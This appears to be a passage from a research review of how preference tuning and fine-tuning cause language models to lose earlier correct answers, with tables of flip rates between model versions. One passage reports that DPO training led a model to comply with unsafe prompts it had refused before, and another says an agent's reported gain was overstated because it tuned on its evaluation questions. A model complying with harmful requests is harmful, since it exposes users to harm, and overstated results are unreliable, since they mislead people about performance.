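Training is on-policy when it uses responses the current model has just written. GRPO works this way, while supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO use stored responses. fDPO also trains on stored responses, because it uses the current model's responses only to decide which pairs to drop.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning that performed similarly on a new task. Reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better, in both language and robotics models. They found that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, measured on the new task, determined how much the model forgot. Many policies can solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model.

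Two policies can solve a problem equally well but diverge from the original model by very different amounts. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the original model uses the first 30% of the time, uses the second 10% of the time, and otherwise answers wrongly. Among policies that are always correct, the closest to the original uses the first method 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Its divergence from the original, in the direction that RLHF penalises, is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. If every demonstration uses the second method, supervised fine-tuning leads to a policy that always uses it, with a divergence of log 10, or about 2.30.

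Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested whether on-policy training would erase a behaviour that the reward did not depend on. Their fine-tuned Qwen model reasoned in Greek on 98.0% of Greek questions. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty, rewarding correct answers, the requested format and finishing within the length limit, but not the language of the reasoning. Afterwards, the share of reasoning in Greek was 98.2%, while the share of answers without the requested final line had fallen from 24.1% to 2.5%. In a control run with random rewards, 22.1% of answers still lacked that line, so the reward caused nearly all of the improvement. The researchers measured the two behaviours separately, and training changed only one of them substantially. But they ran each reward only once and did not compare GRPO with further supervised training to the same level.

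On-policy training can still drop some of the original model's less common answers, as *ARMOR* found with reasoning paths. The divergence in *RL's Razor* is also an average on the new task, so it predicts overall forgetting better than it predicts how the model's behavior will change on a particular prompt.

### Training close to the ceiling

Further training is riskier when few errors remain, because the model has little left to gain and could lose many correct answers. Atreja and colleagues describe such a case in a small model that sorted user requests into 30 categories and failed on 453 of 2,999. Training on 1,254 examples, including corrected failures, fixed 450 of the 453 and broke one of 198 requests that the old model had classified correctly. The agent then added 17 examples for the remaining errors. Accuracy on the original failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system went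 back to the earlier version.

Atreja and colleagues attribute the fall to interference with what the model had already learned. But the fall amounts to about four requests, and the two versions came from separate training runs, because the system retrains from the original base model each time. The runs weren't repeated with different seeds, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference.

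They also trained Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model already scored 91.7%. Performance first dipped, and the best of 13 attempts reached 93.3%. The agent used the same validation questions to guide its attempts and to report the result, so the 1.6-point gain is probably overstated. *More with Less* (2026) found a similar limit in a model that interprets satellite images. Its captioning score started at about 0.88 and stayed flat or fell in every run, while object detection, which started near zero, improved by up to 7.6 times.

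Small gains near a perfect score are partly unavoidable, since a model that scores 92% cannot improve by 20 points. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) therefore divides each gain by the distance between the starting score and a perfect one. By this measure, Qwen3-8B closed 19% of the gap on ARC-Challenge and 75% on a programming test, where its score rose from 71.3% to 92.7%.

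The same adjustment shrinks the difference between models in the Greek grammar results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report the largest gains for the weakest models. NemotronH rose from 13 correct answers out of 58 to 27 out of 57, and Gpt-OSS from 32 out of 57 to 40 out of 58. The raw gains are 25 and 13 percentage points, but the models closed 32% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. Most of the difference in raw gains therefore reflects NemotronH's lower starting score.

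A model that already scores near the maximum can also get worse because its updates are too large. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that 24 of 682 LoRA runs ended with a validation loss well above the lowest they had reached. All 24 used the highest learning rate tested, and most involved the larger models, which needed lower rates. When a strong model gets worse, it is therefore worth trying a lower learning rate before blaming the choice of prompts.

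## Prompt-by-prompt measurements of gains and losses

An average score can't show whether a loss is selective, so researchers have to compare the old and new models prompt by prompt. Few have done this for preference losses, and most available measurements come from other kinds of model update.

### The best-ranked and worst-ranked pairs

MIPO is a loss that weakens the reference model's influence on pairs that model ranks badly. Jang sorted a set of evaluation pairs by the reference model's margin per token, then measured how the average margin in the top fifth and in the bottom fifth changed during MIPO training.

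| Training loss | Best-ranked fifth | Worst-ranked fifth |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Large rise | Fall |
| MIPO | Slight rise | Clear rise |

For both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, MIPO changed the margins mostly where the reference model was weak, as a selective loss should, while DPO changed them mostly where the reference model was strong.

However, the measure favours MIPO, which trains the margin per token directly, whereas DPO trains the whole-response margin. The two margins can move in opposite directions. For example, if training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response by 20 and that of a 300-token rejected response by 27, the whole-response margin rises by 7, which reduces DPO's loss, but the margin per token falls by 0.01. Some of DPO's apparent failure on the worst-ranked pairs could therefore come from measuring the margin per token.

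A likelihood margin also doesn't measure answer quality. Jang concedes that the margin per token is not an absolute measure of alignment, but expects higher values to go with better performance on a given pair. The Pythia experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this, because ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

The margin also does not show whether probability has moved to a response outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) lists unsafe prompts for which a model generated two refusals before training but complied after DPO. If both responses in a pair are refusals, the margin can rise while the model shifts to a harmful answer.

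### Negative flips

A negative flip is a prompt that the old model answers correctly and the new model answers wrongly. It is the equivalent of a regression in software, where an update breaks something that used to work. The negative flip rate is usually the number of negative flips divided by the number of test prompts, but some papers divide by the number of prompts the old model answered correctly.

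Suppose an old model answers 70 of 100 prompts correctly, and two different updates both raise its score to 75.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old correct answers lost | 2 | 15 |
| Old errors corrected | 7 | 20 |
| New accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Flips as a share of all prompts | 2% | 15% |
| Flips as a share of old correct answers | 2.9% | 21.4% |

The flip rate was first used in image classification. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied it to language and set a training goal of minimising the task loss while keeping the flip rate within a constant limit C. Setting C to zero would allow no lost answers.

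Gradient descent can't use the flip rate directly, because each answer is either right or wrong and the rate changes in jumps. Xie and colleagues instead added a penalty to the loss, the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions. They applied it only to examples where the model in training was making a negative flip. When they replaced a small BERT model with a larger one, the penalty reduced the average flip rate over seven text-classification tasks from 4.57% to 2.91%, and average accuracy also rose slightly.

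Limiting flips is a weaker requirement than the preservation property, because it only keeps correct answers correct and does not fix their probabilities. In the two-prompt example, DPO at β = 0.5 raises the probability of response a from 0.7 to 0.93 on the strong prompt. A test that records only the most probable answer would count no flip, because that answer is a both before and after. Flip counts therefore suit prompts with one correct answer, but they do not detect the loss of variety that concerns Hu and colleagues.

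### Flip rates after preference tuning

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured flips after preference tuning. They took supervised fine-tuned models, mostly Mistral-7B, and trained them with DPO or with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A judge then compared the old and new answers to each test prompt, and a negative flip meant that the judge preferred the old answer.

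The FlipGuard method adds a penalty only where it detects a loss of quality. With PPO, it compares the reward scores of the old model's answer and the policy's answer, and trains the policy towards the old answer if it scored higher. With DPO, it checks whether the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model, and if so raises its probability again. The PPO version therefore protects the old model's own good answers, but the DPO version protects a response from the dataset, which the old model may never have given.

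The table gives the results for DPO with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The middle columns show an ablation that applies the same penalty to every pair.

| Dataset | DPO, lost | DPO, won | Penalty everywhere, lost | Penalty everywhere, won | FlipGuard, lost | FlipGuard, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 39.9% | 35.4% | 32.2% | 41.5% | 31.9% | 45.9% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 32.2% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 42.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% |
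| Summarisation | 48.2% | 27.2% | 34.1% | 51.8% | 23.1% | 56.8% |
| Chinese values (CVALUES) | 53.6% | 28.7% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 28.0% | 51.4% |

Compared with applying the penalty everywhere, applying it selectively reduced flips by 8 to 14 points on three datasets and made almost no difference on UltraFeedback. But ordinary DPO lost more comparisons than it won on three of the four datasets, so part of FlipGuard's benefit may come from preventing training runs from failing altogether.

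These flip rates also overstate the damage, because a judge who compares two random answers from an unchanged model will often prefer the first. On UltraFeedback, about a quarter of the comparisons were ties. With the same share of ties, an unchanged model would lose about 38% of its comparisons, close to DPO's 39.9%. The flip rate also depends on the judge. On the same answers, DPO's flip rate was 24.1% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 55.9% with a reward model.

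The school mathematics test, GSM8K, avoids this problem because each question has a correct answer. The starting model scored 39.87%, and DPO on UltraFeedback reduced this to 5.45%. The model must therefore have lost at least 86% of its correct answers, and more if DPO also corrected some errors. Yet the average over six academic tests fell by only 1.9 points, because scores on truthfulness and common sense rose. The model scored 24.72% on GSM8K with FlipGuard and 24.03% with the penalty applied to every pair, so applying the penalty selectively added little here.

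### Abilities lost in later training

Companies that adapt existing models see similar hidden losses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), some of them at the information company Thomson Reuters, trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a general knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its score for robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

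In Thede and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses. DPO caused smaller ones, and it reversed some of the earlier losses when it followed supervised fine-tuning. The two methods used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function. Penalising all movement away from the original model reduced forgetting, but it also reduced gains on the new task. These results are averages for each ability, which can stay stable despite many flips.

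### Flip rates between released versions

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips between successive public versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They studied five ordinary updates and one much larger jump, from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The tests covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token.

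The table shows the percentage of the old model's correct answers that the new model lost. The change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 (+2.1) | 29.1 (−0.6) | 28.3 (+1.8) | 27.4 (+8.2) | 24.7 (+14.2) |
| GPQA | 41.5 (+4.5) | 29.4 (+1.1) | 30.2 (+1.3) | 44.9 (+2.5) | 47.2 (+7.6) |
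| GSM8K | 2.6 (+3.1) | 8.1 (+4.8) | 23.6 (+12.7) | 4.2 (+9.2) | 4.9 (+35.6) |
| MATH | 5.2 (+7.5) | 20.0 (+23.6) | 55.2 (+1.8) | 6.1 (+19.6) | 17.7 (+32.0) |
| HumanEval | 12.0 (+1.2) | 19.8 (+6.1) | 23.3 (+13.0) | 10.4 (+6.1) | 25.4 (+18.3) |
| MBPP | 13.5 (+2.8) | 10.1 (+2.2) | 14.0 (+9.4) | 11.7 (+8.5) | 12.9 (+15.0) |

Large gains and large losses often occurred together. Gemma 2 answered 14.2% more of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly than its predecessor, but it missed 217 of the 880 that its predecessor had got right. Llama 3.1 had almost the same accuracy as Llama 3 on this test but missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had got right.

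Guessing explains part of this on multiple-choice tests. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many flips it would cause. If a model guesses evenly among k options, it makes one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones. The share of lucky answers is therefore the error rate divided by k − 1. If the new model's errors are independent of the old model's luck, the expected share of flips from guessing is

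(1 − old accuracy) × (1 − new accuracy) / (k − 1).

Applied to the MMLU-Pro results, with ten options per question, this formula reduces the flip rates from between 7% and 12% of all questions to between 2% and 9%. On GPQA, which has four options, it reduces them to zero for all five updates. But the observed GPQA flips are well below the number the formula predicts for the Llama and Mistral updates, and slightly below it for the others. Related models probably tend to guess alike, in which case the correction removes some real losses as well. (These are calculations from the published counts, not results from either paper.)

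With this correction, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused substantial gains in mathematics and low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. They caution that a model that stops answering a question correctly may still have the information but fail to produce it when asked.

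### Predicting which answers an update will lose

A developer who could predict flips could route the risky prompts back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals. Some use one model's output, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring the probability the new model gives the old model's answer, or how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverge.

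They judged each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. A useless signal would do this 50% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the new model ranked the flip as riskier 82–85% of the time. Low confidence was also usually sufficient on GSM8K. On MATH and the programming tests, comparisons between versions often added information, but the best signal varied from one update to the next. Combining signals rarely helped.

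The results were worse without an answer key. The score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to 59–63% when the test also included questions the old model had got wrong, because a signal that detects likely errors doesn't show whether the old model would have done better. A measure of how much the answer probabilities had changed scored 67–77% on all questions. It scored 94–100% when the test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, but on those questions any change of answer is an error by definition.

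Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of prompts to the old model. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, this repaired 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or three problems. For the Llama update on MBPP, it repaired 8 of 26 flips but lost 8 answers that the new model had gotten right. They chose the risk signals after seeing the results, so a developer would probably do worse.

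Shenfeld and colleagues found that average KL divergence predicted overall forgetting in their experiments, but Sheng and Lu found no consistent relationship between the two on individual prompts. A KL penalty that treats equal divergences the same will therefore restrain some harmless changes and allow some harmful ones.

### Real losses and sampling noise

A language model that samples its answers can get a question right once and wrong the next time without any training in between. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each model every question ten times. The study used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions and two of the same updates, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3. It borrowed a test from clinical psychology, the reliable change index:

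index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference.

A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and a value below −1.96 as a reliable loss. For the Qwen update, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse, so a gain of 2.8 points in accuracy came from much larger changes in both directions. (For Llama, the paper gives two incompatible totals of changed questions, 426 and 591.)

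Single answers were a poor guide to these changes. For Llama, comparing one answer from each version flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten samples. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

However, the index counts many chance differences as reliable changes. Its standard error is an average over all questions, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, so it is too small for questions the model gets right only some of the time. In both updates, a difference of two answers in ten is enough to count as reliable. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and nothing changes, two batches of ten answers will still differ by two or more correct answers about 50% of the time. The largest changes are more convincing. Among the Qwen questions counted as reliably changed, the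 median shift was 0.90, or nine answers in ten, which sampling noise almost never produces.

Cacioli also swapped the old and new labels at random and found that Qwen's 254 losses were within the resulting range, which extended to 299. Random swapping would put about 280 of the 560 changed questions in each direction, and rarely more than 299. The test therefore doesn't establish that the losses were noise, only that they did not outnumber the gains.

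Selecting prompts by the old model's score on one test also biases the measured change. Some of its correct answers were lucky, so its score on the prompts it answered correctly will tend to fall on a second test even if the model is unchanged. Scores on weak prompts will tend to rise for the same reason. In the Llama comparison, accuracy fell on 105 of the 187 questions where it was initially high and rose on none, while it rose on 163 of the 454 where it was initially low and fell on none. Using one batch of answers to select the prompts and a fresh batch to measure the change would remove this bias.

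Repeated sampling cannot remove the variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues retrained the same BERT model with a different random seed and found flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of examples in four tasks, although accuracy hardly changed. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found at least 1.55% in a similar test on other language tasks. Xie and colleagues reduced flips from a change of seed by 56% by combining the votes of five models, which averaged out some of this variation without using the old model. A flip can therefore be a real difference between two models without being caused by the training loss.

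### Limiting losses while adding a new behaviour

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) applies the constrained form of the problem to abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no valid answer. The aim is to abstain correctly as often as possible while limiting how many correct answers the model loses. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers multiple-choice questions about images and abstains by choosing "none of the above".

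Zhang's method, ReFrain, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's scores for its first output token to estimate how likely the question is to be answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang uses separate data to choose the highest threshold that keeps the number of lost answers within the permitted limit.

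The comparison starts from a model that had just learned 57 new correct answers through fine-tuning. Losses and corrections are counts out of 5,626 answerable questions.

| Method | Correct abstention | Answers lost | Errors corrected | New answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.63% | – | – | 57 |
| ReFrain, limit of zero | 61.94% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, limit of 0.5% | 74.05% | 8 | 0 | 55 |
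| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on abstention | 87.47% | 140 | 33 | 23 |

EmbLoRA, an earlier method that updates the model's weights, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but this was the net result of 62 losses and 41 corrections. It also lost 17 of the 57 answers the model had just learned. ReFrain preserves more because it can only replace an answer with an abstention, but this also means it can never correct a wrong answer to an answerable question. With the loss limit set to 1%, the actual loss on test data was 1.24%, so the limit is not a guarantee.

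On a second set of images, ReFrain kept all 836 of the model's correct answers at both settings. The fine-tuned model lost only four and correctly abstained more often, so the number of correct answers lost by changing the weights depends heavily on the data.

Image classification offers evidence that training can reduce flips while still changing the weights. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) updated classifiers to recognise additional categories. During training only, they added a bonus to the scores of the new categories, which forced the model to separate the old categories more clearly. They also trained it to imitate correct predictions from the old model and from a separately trained new model. On ImageNet, flips fell from 9.15% to 6.09% with almost no change in overall error. Unlike open-ended responses, though, classification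 has a fixed set of correct labels.

### Attributing flips to a training loss

Comparing versions of a model can't show whether a particular preference loss is selective, because developers change the training data and several stages of training at once. The FlipGuard experiments isolate the loss better, since they compare DPO with and without an added penalty from the same starting model. The tests of EXPO, HyPO and MIPO described earlier report average scores or margins instead of flips. A drop in average score gives only the minimum number of correct answers lost. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the drops in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score imply that HyPO lost at least 59 correct answers and DPO at least 17. Either method could have lost many more if it also corrected answers that had been wrong.

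A direct test would involve training the same reference model on the same data with each loss, using several random seeds, and sampling repeated answers to prompts the reference model handles well. It would need many such prompts. If one loss caused flips on 5% of 1,000 of these prompts and another on 7%, the difference would be only about 1.9 standard errors, before allowing for variation between seeds.
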